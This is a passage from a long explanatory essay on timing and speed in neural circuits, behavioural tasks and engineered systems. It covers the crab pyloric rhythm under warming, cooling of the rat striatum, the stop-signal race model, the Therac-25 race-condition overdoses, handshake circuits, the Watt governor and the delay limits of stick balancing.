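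Tang and colleagues removed the part of the nervous system that generates the rhythm, pinned it out in a dish and controlled the temperature of the salt water flowing over it, so the whole circuit warmed or cooled together. In seven preparations, warming from 7 to 23 °C raised the frequency from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, shortening each cycle from about 1.4 seconds to a third of a second. The Q₁₀ of the frequency, the factor by which it increases for a 10 °C rise, was 2.32.

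An event's phase is its delay from the start of the cycle, divided by the length of the cycle. If a neuron starts to fire 0.4 of the way through the cycle at both temperatures, its phase is the same, although the delay is about 570 ms in the cold and about 140 ms in the warmth. Tang and colleagues tracked five such events. The Q₁₀s of their phases ranged from 0.94 to 1.04, and none differed significantly from 1, the value for no change. When they stretched the voltage traces from different temperatures to the same length, the traces almost coincided. They also cooled four preparations back down and found no sign that the direction of the temperature change mattered.

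With only seven preparations, small shifts could have gone undetected. The phase at which the LP neuron stops firing had a Q₁₀ of 0.94. If that figure is accurate, the neuron stops about 9 per cent earlier in the cycle at 23 °C than at 7 °C. Even so, the cycle was four times as fast at 23 °C as at 7 °C, and the relative timing of its parts hardly changed.

### Matched temperature sensitivities

Simple arithmetic shows why this constancy is surprising. Suppose that one process determines the length of the cycle and another determines the delay before a neuron fires. Let q_f be the Q₁₀ of the frequency and q_d the Q₁₀ of the process behind the delay. Warming by ΔT degrees shortens the cycle by a factor of q_f^(ΔT/10) and the delay by a factor of q_d^(ΔT/10). If the original phase was φ, the new one is

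φ × (q_f / q_d)^(ΔT/10).

The phase stays the same only if q_f and q_d are equal. If q_f is 2.3 and q_d is 1.5, a neuron that fired at 0.4 of the cycle fires at 0.79 after 16 °C of warming. If q_d is 3 instead, the neuron fires at 0.26.

The processes that Tang and colleagues measured in the LP neuron were not equally sensitive to temperature:

| Process | Q₁₀ |
|---|---|
| Overall ease with which current crosses the membrane | 1.56 |
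| Inhibitory current from other neurons | 2.29 |
| Speed at which the current I_A switches on | 3.00 |
| Speed at which the current I_h switches on | 3.36 |
| Speed at which I_A switches off | 3.78 |

I_h makes the LP neuron fire sooner after the inhibition ends, and I_A makes it fire later. Because warming speeds up both currents by similar factors, Tang and colleagues propose that the two effects stay roughly in balance and that the delay before the neuron fires shrinks in proportion to the cycle.

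Tang and colleagues tested this with 1,304 computer models of the LP neuron. When they gave all the neuron's own currents a Q₁₀ of 1.5, it fired too late in the cycle at high temperatures. With a Q₁₀ of 3 it fired too early, and with a Q₁₀ of 2 its phase stayed almost constant. Using the measured values for I_A and I_h made the phase steadier, especially if the other currents had a low Q₁₀. They concluded that the phase should be steadiest when the Q₁₀s of all the relevant currents are close to the Q₁₀ of the frequency, about 2.3.

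In another test, they took 1,270 models of a pacemaker neuron that all fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C, and gave the opening and closing of every channel a Q₁₀ of 2. Only 60.5 per cent burst throughout the range from 7 to 23.5 °C with a frequency that rose steadily with temperature. Others, for example, switched to single spikes or burst more slowly as they warmed. A neuron's pattern survives if all its time constants change by the same factor, but cooling slowed only some of them in these models, even though every channel had the same Q₁₀. The channels opened and closed more slowly but could carry as much current as before, so the membrane still charged at its old pace.

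*Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a search for model circuits that keep the whole three-part rhythm in proportion. Each model required values for 31 conductances, which determine how much current the channels and synapses can carry, and for 24 Q₁₀s. Random guessing had virtually no chance of finding a suitable combination, but an optimization method found some. In crabs, suitable combinations presumably arose through evolution.

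Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, blocked I_h with cesium and warmed the pyloric circuit from 11 to 21 °C. The block lowered the Q₁₀ of the frequency from about 1.75 to about 1.35, and the LP neuron's burst started and ended progressively earlier in the cycle as the temperature rose. The burst started earlier even though I_h normally hastens LP's firing, but phase also depends on the length of the cycle, which the same treatment altered. The result supports the claim that phase constancy needs matched components, and suggests that the balance involves more than two currents in one cell.

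### Where the rhythm breaks down

The rhythm fails outside a certain temperature range. Kushinsky, Morozova and Marder (2019), in *In vivo effects of temperature on the heart and pyloric rhythms*, recorded it in living crabs as they warmed the water from 11 to 28 °C. The rhythm sped up, then broke down at a temperature that differed from crab to crab, and returned when the crab cooled. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that in two crab species the rhythm stayed regular over a range of about 30 °C and stopped at both the cold and the hot end. Within that range, the phases changed with temperature, and differently in each species, so the near-perfect constancy in Jonah crabs is not typical of every crab. The breakdown temperature can also change. *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* describes how chemical signals from elsewhere in the nervous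 system can restore a rhythm that a change of temperature has stopped.

These failures show that temperature does more than change the speed of every process by the same factor. Cooling a real brain also falls far short of the thousandfold slowdown in the speed-switch experiment. With a Q₁₀ of 2.32, slowing the crab's rhythm a thousand times would take about 82 °C of cooling, and the circuit would freeze long before that.

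### Rats judging a second and a half

The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, helps animals choose what to do and when. While a rat waits, its striatal neurons pass through a reproducible series of activity states. In *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015) found that this series ran faster when rats judged an interval to be long and slower when they judged it to be short. But the correlation did not prove that the striatum was the timer. Rats might judge time by how far they have moved, for example, and striatal activity might merely reflect the movement.

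Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, changed the speed of the striatum directly. In their task, a rat pokes its nose into a port and hears two tones separated by 0.6 to 2.4 seconds of silence. To earn water, it must then go to one side port if the interval was shorter than 1.5 seconds and to the opposite one if it was longer. Trained rats were almost always right about the shortest and longest intervals and made most of their mistakes near 1.5 seconds.

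Silver probes carried heat to or from the striatum on both sides of the brain. In six rats, the temperature at the probe tips fell by 5.1 or 2.7 °C, or rose by 1.5 °C, for three minutes at a time, with three minutes at normal temperature in between. Another five rats had an earlier device that could only cool mildly. All 11 chose "short" more often when the striatum was cold. In the group of six, stronger cooling caused a larger shift, and warming caused a shift toward "long".

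A timer that runs slow or fast would produce these mistakes. Suppose the rat has learned to choose "long" if the striatum has passed the state it normally reaches at 1.5 seconds. If the striatum runs 10 per cent slow, it reaches that state only after about 1.67 seconds, so the rat chooses "short" for an interval of 1.62 seconds. If it runs 10 per cent fast, it reaches that state after about 1.36 seconds, so the rat chooses "long" for an interval of 1.38 seconds.

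The probes passed through the motor cortex on their way to the striatum, so Monteiro and colleagues heated and cooled the motor cortex in four other rats. This affected the rats' choices significantly less than heating and cooling the striatum did. Cooling the striatum slowed a process behind the choice, but it did not make the rats walk to the ports in slow motion. Video showed that they took similar paths, and that their average speed fell slightly whether the striatum was cold or warm.

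The evidence that temperature changed the pace of the striatum comes from four anesthetized rats. Pulses of light set off waves of activity, which the researchers recorded in 335 neurons. Cooling stretched the pattern of activity and warming compressed it, and stretching fitted the data better than a simple delay. Nobody recorded the neurons while a rat with a cold striatum was making a choice, so the account depends on the assumption that temperature affects an awake striatum in the same way.

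As the rats adapted, temperature had less effect on their choices over the first few sessions. They received water only for correct choices, so they had a way to learn that their timing was off. Slowing part of an animal can thus change its behavior at first but matter less once the rest of the animal has adjusted.

### Other ways to disturb the timer

In a later study, *Complementary cognitive roles for D2-MSNs and D1-MSNs during interval timing* (2025), researchers used light to suppress either of the two main types of striatal neuron in mice, and in both cases the mice responded later. Drugs that blocked the corresponding dopamine receptors also delayed the mice's responses, and made it harder to read the elapsed time from the neurons' activity. So a late response can come from a disrupted timer as well as from a slow one. The warming results help distinguish these possibilities, because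 if temperature only disrupted the striatum, warming and cooling should have pushed the rats' choices in the same direction.

*Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) concerns mice that had learned to time a lick. Activity in their frontal cortex ramped up until they licked, more slowly when the lick was late. When the researchers briefly silenced the frontal cortex, the activity soon returned to its previous level and resumed climbing, so the lick was delayed by about the length of the interruption. When they inhibited the striatum, the activity gradually declined and then resumed climbing from the lower level, so the lick was delayed by more than the interruption. They describe the first effect as pausing the timer and the second as rewinding it. Pausing changes only the timer's pace, while rewinding also makes it repeat some of its states.

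Brains also change the pace of their own timers. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* describes monkeys that had to produce an interval of either 800 or 1,500 ms, depending on the color of a cue. Neurons in one part of the frontal cortex went through the same series of states in both cases, but faster for the short interval. Neurons in the thalamus that send signals to this area instead fired at a steady level that depended on the cue. In a circuit like this, the pace relative to the outside world distinguishes one response from the other, so a description that listed only the order of the states would omit the monkey's choice of interval.

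### What the slowed part has to keep up with

Cooling HVC in a finch or the striatum in a rat slows one brain region while the rest of the animal stays warm. The finch sings the same song more slowly, but the rat makes different choices, because only the rat's slowed region has to keep up with an outside event. HVC sets the pace for the areas and muscles below it, and the song doesn't have to match the timing of anything outside the bird. In the rat's task, the experimenter sets when the second tone sounds, so slowing the striatum changes whether it reaches its state for 1.5 seconds before or after the tone.

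Cooling the whole rat would not correct its choices unless the experimenter slowed the tones as well. The crab's circuit did not have this problem because Tang and colleagues had separated it from the stomach and the food, and everything that affected its rhythm was in the same dish.

The effect of cooling also depends on which processes a region controls. Monteiro and colleagues mention an experiment on singing mice in which cooling part of the motor cortex slowed some aspects of the song without changing the length of individual notes. Unlike in the finch, cooling changed the song's proportions.

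### Changes other than speed

None of these experiments changed speed alone. In the anesthetized rats, striatal neurons fired less often at rest when they were either warmer or colder than normal, which a change of pace would not explain. The probes' effect on temperature also faded over about 6 mm, so neurons at different distances must have slowed by different amounts. The researchers could also use only a limited range of temperatures. Margarida Pexirra, one of the lead authors, told the Champalimaud Foundation (2023) that too much cooling would have shut the activity down and that too much warming risked permanent damage.

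Cooling can even affect parts of the same neuron differently. *Mild Focal Cooling Decouples Dendrites to Reconfigure Cortical Output* (2026) reports that cooling the surface of the cortex by about 4 °C affected the upper branches of large neurons whose cell bodies lie deeper, and weakened the link between the branches and the cell body. The animals' sense of touch became less precise, but their rhythmic movements continued, so observing those movements alone would not have revealed the change.

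The experiments do not measure experience either. A song and a stomach rhythm are outputs, and the crab's circuit had been removed from the animal. The rats' choices come closest, but they show only how a rat classified an interval, not how long the interval felt. A rat would go to the same port whether the interval seemed short to it or it felt nothing unusual and misjudged the interval.

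## Races between processes in stopping a movement and in a radiotherapy machine

Cooling a rat's striatum changed its choices because the slowed activity lost a race with the second tone. A similar race occurs when people try to cancel a movement they are already preparing, as when a driver about to accelerate sees the light turn red.

Psychologists study this race with the stop-signal task. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which an arrow points left or right and the subject presses the matching key as quickly as possible. On a quarter of the trials, a pair of Xs replaces the arrow after a short delay, and the subject must try not to press. Stopping is usually easy if the delay is short and very hard if it is long. Many experimenters lengthen the delay by 50 ms after each success and shorten it by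 50 ms after each failure, until the subject fails about half the time.

Gordon Logan and William Cowan proposed the standard explanation in 1984. In their model, the arrow starts a "go" process and the stop signal starts a "stop" process, and the two run independently. If the go process takes a time G, the stop process takes S and the signal comes D after the arrow, the subject presses the key when

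G < D + S.

Nobody can measure S directly, because a successful stop produces no response to time, but the model allows an indirect estimate. Suppose a subject still presses the key on 70 per cent of trials when the stop signal comes at 300 ms. If the signal doesn't affect the go process, these should be the trials with the fastest go process. If 70 per cent of the subject's ordinary responses take less than 520 ms, the stop process must have finished at about 520 ms, so it took about 220 ms.

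### Slowing the subject, the signal or one process

In the following examples, the go process normally takes 450 ms and the stop process 220 ms, with no variation from trial to trial.

| What changes | Signal | Stop finishes | Go finishes | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 ms | 520 ms | 450 ms | happens |
| Subject and signal both twice as slow | 600 ms | 1,040 ms | 900 ms | happens |
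| Only the subject twice as slow | 300 ms | 740 ms | 900 ms | withheld |
| Only an earlier signal | 200 ms | 420 ms | 450 ms | withheld |
| Earlier signal, stop process twice as slow | 200 ms | 640 ms | 450 ms | happens |

If the subject and the signal both slow by a factor of two, all the times double and the go process still wins. If only the subject slows, the signal arrives a third of the way through the go process instead of two thirds, so the subject withholds the movement and is better at stopping than before.

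The movement happens only if the signal comes later than G − S, which is 230 ms for the normal subject and 230k ms for a subject slowed by a factor k. With the signal at 300 ms, the normal subject moves, but a slowdown of about 31 per cent is enough to prevent the movement. With the signal at 200 ms, the normal subject does not move, but would if the stop process alone slowed by about 14 per cent.

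An experimenter who kept adjusting the delay could miss the slowdown by looking only at the success rate. The delay would settle near 460 ms instead of 230 ms, so the slowed subject would again fail about half the time.

In the automaton with two chains and a latch, a single switch started both chains. Here the experimenter starts the second process, so, as with the rat's tones, slowing the subject preserves the result only if the experimenter slows down too. Slowing only the subject changes whether they press the key, not just when, and this may change what they do and think next.

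### How independent the two processes are

The last row of the table assumes that slowing the stop process does not affect the go process. If the two affected each other, we could not predict the result just by doubling one number. The prediction for a uniform slowdown does not need this assumption, because any interaction between the processes would slow down with them.

The model assumes independence in two senses. Context independence means that the go process takes the same range of times whether or not a stop signal appears. Stochastic independence means that, on a given trial, the duration of one process is unrelated to the duration of the other. Together they imply that responses on failed stop trials will be faster on average than ordinary responses, because the stop process cancels the slow ones. Verbruggen and colleagues advise researchers to check this for every subject, and not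 to estimate S if the failed-stop responses are slower.

In *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks* (2021), Bissett, Jones and colleagues tested the prediction on 860,568 trials from 675 people. They compared each failed stop with an ordinary response on the trial just before it, so that gradual changes in a subject's speed would not distort the result. The prediction usually held when the signal came at least 200 ms after the arrow. At shorter delays, responses on failed stop trials were on average slower than ordinary ones, which contradicts the model.

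Failures are rare at short delays, and only 6 of the 25 experimental conditions individually showed a statistically significant violation. The strongest evidence comes from pooling the conditions. The problem affects a lot of data, since about half of the stop trials had delays of 200 ms or less. When Bissett and colleagues left out delays under 200 ms, their estimates of S fell in 24 of the 25 conditions.

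Subjects sometimes miss the signal, but they would then respond as fast as usual, so this can't explain the slower responses. Bissett and colleagues suggest that a weak stop signal may slow the go process without canceling it, and that an early signal has more time to do this. This would violate context independence.

Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, show that the same pattern could arise if go and stop times are not stochastically independent. For example, suppose a subject is alert on half the trials, with a go time of 400 ms and a stop time of 150 ms, and drowsy on the rest, with times of 600 ms and 500 ms. If the signal comes at 150 ms, the subject stops in time when alert, but presses the key at 600 ms when drowsy. Every failed stop is then slower than the average go time of 500 ms, although the signal never affected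 the go process. If the signal comes at 300 ms, the subject fails to stop in either state, so the average response time on failed stop trials is also 500 ms and the discrepancy disappears.

Drowsiness has this effect only because it slows stopping more than going. If it made both processes 1.5 times as slow, going would take 600 ms and stopping 225 ms when the subject was drowsy. With a signal at 300 ms, the alert subject would fail to stop and the drowsy one would succeed, so responses on failed stop trials would be faster than average, as the standard model predicts. So in this example, trial-to-trial changes in a pace shared by both processes would not explain the violations.

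Later experiments have given mixed results. Colonius and colleagues report that *Proactively Adjusting Stopping* (Doekemeijer, Dewulf and colleagues, 2023) found no violations, and suggest that task complexity may matter. In *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop-Signal Task*, subjects compared numbers. When the numbers were five apart, responses averaged 483 ms on failed stop trials and 545 ms on ordinary trials. When the numbers were one apart, which made the comparison harder, the averages were 550 and 571 ms, and the difference was not statistically significant.

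Independence also tends to fail when people must stop one movement and continue another. *Restart errors reaction time of a two-step inhibition process* found that independence held when subjects had to stop both movements but not when they had to stop only one. The proposed explanation is that people stop everything and then restart the movement they need. A late response may then come from a restart rather than from a go process that won the race.

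Brain recordings raise another difficulty, because neurons that shift the gaze and neurons that keep it fixed inhibit each other, which is hard to reconcile with independent processes. Colonius and colleagues describe a proposal by Jeffrey Schall and others that the two processes develop separately most of the time and interact strongly only at the end. If so, the table's arithmetic is a good approximation. The signal in the table's last row comes at the edge of the range where violations are common. But even if it delayed the go process by 100 ms, that process would finish at 550 ms, before the stop process at 640 ms.

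### The Therac-25

A race between a typist and a radiotherapy machine led to the deaths of two patients in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The machine, the Therac-25, was made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It was computer-controlled and treated tumors with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson (2017) reports in *The Therac-25* that it gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

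The machine produced X-rays by firing a powerful electron beam at a metal target. For electron treatment, it used a much weaker beam spread over the treatment area. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The danger was that the machine might fire the powerful beam while the turntable was set for electron treatment.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident in Tyler on March 21, 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to get back to the bottom of the screen. The machine displayed "beam ready", so she turned on the beam. It stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The machine often paused for minor reasons, so she pressed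 the key to proceed, and it fired again. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later. On April 11 the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks later.

AECL later explained the fault, although Leveson and Turner note that its account leaves some questions unanswered. The main steps were:

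1. When the operator entered a mode, one part of the program looked up the beam settings for it and began to set several magnets, which took about 8 seconds in total.
2. This part of the program should have checked for corrections throughout, but a programming mistake meant that it checked only while setting the first magnet.
3. If the operator changed the mode after that, another part of the program moved the turntable to match the new mode.
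4. If the operator was back at the bottom of the screen when the magnets were ready, the first part treated the entry as complete and kept the old beam settings.

The operator's speed therefore determined whether the fault appeared. If she corrected the entry in 6 seconds, she finished before the magnets did, and the machine kept the wrong settings. A tester who typed the same keys in the same order but took 12 seconds would not have triggered the fault. If the machine had also run at half speed, its magnets would have taken 16 seconds and the slow tester would have triggered the fault.

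This is why AECL's engineers missed the problem. After the first accident, they tested the machine for a day without reproducing Malfunction 54, and the clinic put it back into service on April 7. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. Leveson and Turner report that Hager needed practice before he could type quickly enough to produce the fault at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

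An even faster operator might have been safe, because according to AECL the program would have detected a change of mode made while it was setting the first magnet.

The harm also depended on the surrounding equipment. The older Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed patients in Texas, but it had separate protective circuits that prevented the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the error was only a nuisance. The physicist Frank Borger noticed that its Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, and he traced this to the unusual ways they edited their entries.

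### A counter that returned to zero

A different race caused another overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the operator prepared the machine, the program repeatedly ran a set-up test. The program checked the turntable's position only if a certain variable was not zero. It added 1 to this variable on each pass, but the variable could hold only the values 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

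Leveson and Turner explain that the operator pressed the "set" button at the moment the variable reached zero. The beam came on at full energy with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient, who should have received 86 rads, may have received 8,000 to 10,000. Typing faster or slower would not reliably have prevented this accident, since it might have moved the keypress toward or away from the moment the variable reached zero. Setting the variable to 1 on each pass, instead of adding 1, would have eliminated the race.

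AECL's first response to the Tyler accidents was to tell clinics to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts, which meant operators would have to re-enter the whole prescription to correct a mistake. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. In February 1987, after the Yakima accident, the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the machine for routine treatment. The eventual changes included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did.

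Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official, Ed Miller, who concluded that "timing is of critical importance" in such software. Both faults required the operator to act within a very narrow time window, and people had used the machines for thousands of hours without finding either fault. Testing a program at one pace is therefore weak evidence that it will work at another.

### Making each step wait for the last

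AECL's repair of the Tyler fault added a variable that showed whether the cursor had left the bottom of the screen. The program would not move on to the next phase until the cursor returned, so it now waited however long the operator took to finish.

Some engineers apply the same idea to every step of a circuit. Most computer chips have a clock, and the interval between its ticks must be long enough for the slowest part to finish under the worst conditions. Asynchronous circuits have no clock. Their parts coordinate by exchanging signals called handshakes, for instance as follows:

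1. The sender puts out some data and switches on a "request" signal.
2. The receiver takes the data and switches on an "acknowledge" signal.
3. The sender switches off the request.
4. The receiver switches off the acknowledgment, and the next exchange can begin.

The receiver could take a nanosecond or an hour, and the same data would pass in the same order. A circuit is speed-independent if it works correctly whatever the delays in its gates, the small components that combine signals. Designers of these circuits usually assume that wire delays are negligible. A delay-insensitive circuit works correctly whatever the delays in its gates and wires.

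In *The Limitations to Delay-Insensitivity in Asynchronous Circuits*, Martin (1990) showed that very few circuits are fully delay-insensitive. If every gate has a single output, such a circuit can combine signals only with C-elements. A C-element's output switches on when all its inputs are on, switches off when all are off, and otherwise stays as it was.

An AND gate's output is on only when both inputs are on, so when it switches on, both signals must have arrived. But the output switches off as soon as either input does, so it doesn't show whether the other input has switched off too. The next exchange could then begin while the old signal is still in the wire. A C-element prevents this by switching on only after both inputs are on and switching off only after both are off. However, it can only wait for signals, and useful circuits also have to choose between alternatives.

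In *The Eventual C-Element Theorem for Delay-Insensitive Asynchronous Circuits* (2017), Manohar and Moses found that Martin's proof covered fewer circuits than engineers had thought. They gave counterexamples to some of its assumptions and results and set out to repair the theorem with a different model of circuits.

Practical designs therefore keep a few assumptions about relative timing. Keller, Katelman and Martin, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Timing Assumption for Speed-Independent Circuits*, identified exactly which assumption speed-independent circuits need. Where a wire splits, the signal must reach the end of one branch before a signal starting from another branch can pass through a particular series of gates. If the wire takes 10 picoseconds and the gates take 100, the circuit works. It still works if both become a thousand times slower, but it may fail if only the wire becomes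 more than ten times slower. So even these circuits contain races, although the designer can make sure that the right signal arrives first by a wide margin.

Signals that switch slowly can cause a different problem. *Delay Insensitivity Does Not Mean Slope Insensitivity!* reports simulations in which C-elements could malfunction when their input voltages changed very gradually. A signal that arrives late is harmless if it switches quickly.

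Some races are also part of the task itself. Bush and Josephs (1996) point out in *Some limitations to speed-independence in asynchronous circuits* that no speed-independent circuit exists for some specifications. If a circuit has to respond to whichever of two outside signals comes first, it needs a component that chooses between them. When the signals are almost simultaneous, this component can remain undecided for an unlimited time. Handshakes can make the rest of the circuit wait for the choice, but they can't control the order in which the signals arrive.

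### A mind built with handshakes

Suppose engineers rebuilt the subject of the stop-signal task with handshakes between its parts. They could divide time into ticks that each represent 10 ms of the original subject's activity. No part would begin a new tick until every part, including those with nothing to do, had finished the last one. The go process would take 45 ticks and the stop process 22. Making the key press wait for both processes to finish would not work, because most trials have no stop signal and the subject would never press the key on those trials.

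If the signal arrives at tick 30, the stop process would finish at tick 52, so the go process wins at tick 45, as in the original. The go process still wins if some ticks take a microsecond and others take a year, provided that the signal still arrives at tick 30. With handshakes, slowing some of the processes slows all of them together, so their pace may vary but they still share it.

Handshakes do not help if the signal still comes at the same clock time. If every tick takes 20 ms and the signal comes at 300 ms, it arrives at tick 15. The stop process finishes at tick 37, and the subject withholds the movement, just like the slowed subject without handshakes. To match the original in real time, the engineers would have to ensure that every tick took 10 ms, which would again require a clock.

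The rebuilt subject might also be too consistent. A real subject's go and stop times vary, so a signal at 230 ms produces a movement on about half the trials. A version that always counts 45 and 22 ticks would do the same thing every time. To reproduce the original's behavior, the engineers would have to vary the number of ticks, since variation in hardware speed would no longer affect the result.

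Even if the two subjects behaved the same, their parts would depend on one another differently. In the original, if the stop process stalls, the go process carries on and the finger moves. In the rebuilt version, the go process stalls as well. If a drug doubled the duration of every step of the stop process and the signal came at 200 ms, the original would act impulsively, pressing the key at 450 ms, before the stop process could finish at 640 ms. In the rebuilt subject, every tick after the signal would take 20 ms, because the other parts have to wait. The stop process would finish at 640 ms, before the go process could finish at 700 ms, so the rebuilt subject would be slower but would still withhold the movement.

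Whether this is a difference in functional organization depends on the level of description. Chalmers already assumes that all the parts of his automata advance together. If the automaton's steps are the 10 ms ticks, the rebuilt subject implements it, and the handshakes are only part of how it carries out each step. But a description that includes the drug as an input must specify that the drug slows one process and not the other. The rebuilt subject fits that description only if the engineers make the drug add ticks to the stop process, so that the process takes 44 ticks instead of 22.

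A more drastic redesign could remove the race. The engineers could replace the stop process with a rule that cancels the movement if the signal arrives before tick 23. If the original's timing never varied, this rule would give the right result for every signal, apart from a possible tie at tick 23. But the subject would no longer have a stopping process that takes time, competes with the preparation of the movement and can come close to succeeding. Its organization would therefore be different at the level of detail where stopping and preparation are separate parts, even though an experimenter who recorded only key presses would find no difference.

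## A slowed mind in a world that keeps its pace

In the stop-signal task, a slowed subject wins or loses a single race with one signal. Other tasks require continuous correction, and each correction affects the next error. If a system doing such a task slows down while its surroundings do not, a late correction can make the next error larger. Engineers have calculated exactly how much delay some of these systems can tolerate, which helps show what a slowed mind would keep and lose.

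### The Watt governor

Tim van Gelder and Robert Port objected that computational models leave out timing. In 1995, van Gelder suggested that the mind may be less like a computer than like the Watt governor, a device from 1788 that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, describes the problem the governor solved. An engine that drives several looms slows down when somebody connects another loom and speeds up when somebody disconnects one. A worker could adjust the steam valve each time, but might not react quickly enough.

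In the governor, the engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms that carry heavy balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the valve, so the engine gets less steam and slows down. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. No part of the device measures the speed, records it as a symbol and calculates a response. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other.

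Let θ be the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω the speed of the engine, n the gear ratio between engine and spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction. The arms then obey

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt.

The first term is the outward swing, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third slows the arms so they can settle. Once the arms settle, the first two terms cancel, which gives cos θ = g/(l n²ω²).

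A centrifugal governor with arms 30 cm long holds them at about 45 degrees when its spindle turns 65 times a minute. Below about 55 turns a minute, the arms hang straight down. If the engine and governor both ran at half speed, the spindle would turn about 32 times a minute and the valve would stay fully open whatever the load. The governor would fail because halving its speed quarters the accelerations of its parts, while gravity stays the same. Gravity would have to be a quarter as strong to bring the arms back to 45 degrees. An engineer could instead make the arms four times as long, or change the gears to restore the spindle's old speed.

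A governor can also fail because the engine responds too quickly. In 1868 about 75,000 steam engines in England alone had Watt governors, according to *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021), but they were often unstable and accidents were common. Sotomayor, Mello and Braga, in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System*, derive the condition for the engine to settle at a steady speed:

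bIη/m > 1.

Here b is the friction in the governor, m is the mass of each ball, I is the inertia of the engine's flywheel, and η is how much the steady speed changes when the load changes. A lighter flywheel changes speed more quickly. If bIη/m is 1.5, halving the flywheel's inertia reduces it to 0.75, and small disturbances then grow into oscillations, even though the governor hasn't changed. Like the product kd for the shower, bIη/m has no units, and it stays the same if the engine and governor slow down together and gravity weakens to match.

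The condition cannot hold if η is zero, so this kind of governor cannot keep the engine at exactly the same speed under every load. Weinberger points out that most descriptions, including van Gelder's, get this wrong. The steady speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the load, so a load 10 per cent heavier lowers it by about 5 per cent. Weinberger thinks it is more accurate to say that the governor matches the supply of steam to the demand for work. In either description, the governor's function is a relation to an engine and a load, so a list of the governor's own states in the right order would not show whether it performs that function.

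### Why delay limits balancing

Balancing a stick on the hand is a similar task with a person in the governor's place. The person sees the stick tilt and moves the hand to correct it, but only after a delay for seeing, deciding and moving. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, model a stick of length L whose tilt φ is small. If the delay is τ, the tilt obeys

φ″(t) = aφ(t) − pφ(t − τ) − dφ′(t − τ),

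where a = 3g/(2L) and each prime stands for a rate of change. The first term on the right is gravity, which makes any tilt grow. The other two are the person's responses to the tilt and to its speed, with strengths p and d, and both depend on what the stick was doing τ seconds ago.

A rough calculation shows where the limit comes from. For slow movements, the tilt τ seconds ago was about φ − τφ′ + ½τ²φ″, and its speed was about φ′ − τφ″. Substituting these into the equation gives

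(1 + ½pτ² − dτ)φ″ + (d − pτ)φ′ + (p − a)φ = 0.

The stick can settle only if all three brackets are positive, which imposes three requirements:

1. p must be greater than a, or the response to the tilt will be weaker than gravity.
2. d must be greater than pτ, because the response to the tilt is out of date and tends to push the stick too far.
3. d must be less than 1/τ + ½pτ, because the response to speed is out of date as well.

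Requirements 2 and 3 are compatible only if p is less than 2/τ². Since p must also be greater than a, balancing is possible only if a is less than 2/τ². The longest possible delay is therefore

τ = √(2/a) = √(4L/3g),

which is also the result of the exact analysis. For a stick one metre long, it is about 0.37 seconds. Rearranged, the formula says that the shortest stick a person can balance has a length of ¾gτ², so doubling the delay makes the shortest stick four times as long.

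*Control at stability's edge minimizes energetic costs* (Milton, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) reports a delay of 0.23 seconds in expert stick balancers. If everything in such a person ran ten times as slowly, the delay would be 2.3 seconds.

| Situation | Delay | Longest delay for a 1 m stick | Shortest stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 0.23 s | 0.37 s | 0.39 m |
| Person slowed tenfold | 2.3 s | 0.37 s | 39 m |
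| Person slowed tenfold, gravity a hundredth as strong | 2.3 s | 3.7 s | 0.39 m |

The slowed person could balance only a stick about as tall as a twelve-storey building, assuming they could hold it. If gravity were a hundredth as strong, the one-metre stick would fall slowly enough for them to balance it as before.

The exact limit depends on what supports the stick. *Semi-discretization and the time-delayed PDA feedback control of human balance* (Insperger, Milton and Stepan, 2015) assumes a weightless support, for which the limit is √(L/3g), or 0.18 seconds for a one-metre stick. A person who also responded to the stick's acceleration could raise that to nearly 0.26 seconds. The equations in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) give a more general limit of √(cL/3g), where c is 1 for a weightless support and approaches 4 for one much heavier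 than the stick. For a 100-gram stick moved by a real hand and forearm, c is about 3.8, so the limit is close to 0.37 seconds, and no value of c brings it near 2.3 seconds.

### What people can do about a delay

Kovacs and colleagues tested the formula by adding delays to a computer task in which 27 people moved a mouse to balance a virtual stick. The participants' own delay averaged 270 ms, and the equipment added about 122 ms. The experimenters then added up to 300 ms more, in steps of 50 ms, and looked for the shortest stick that each person could keep balanced for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts.

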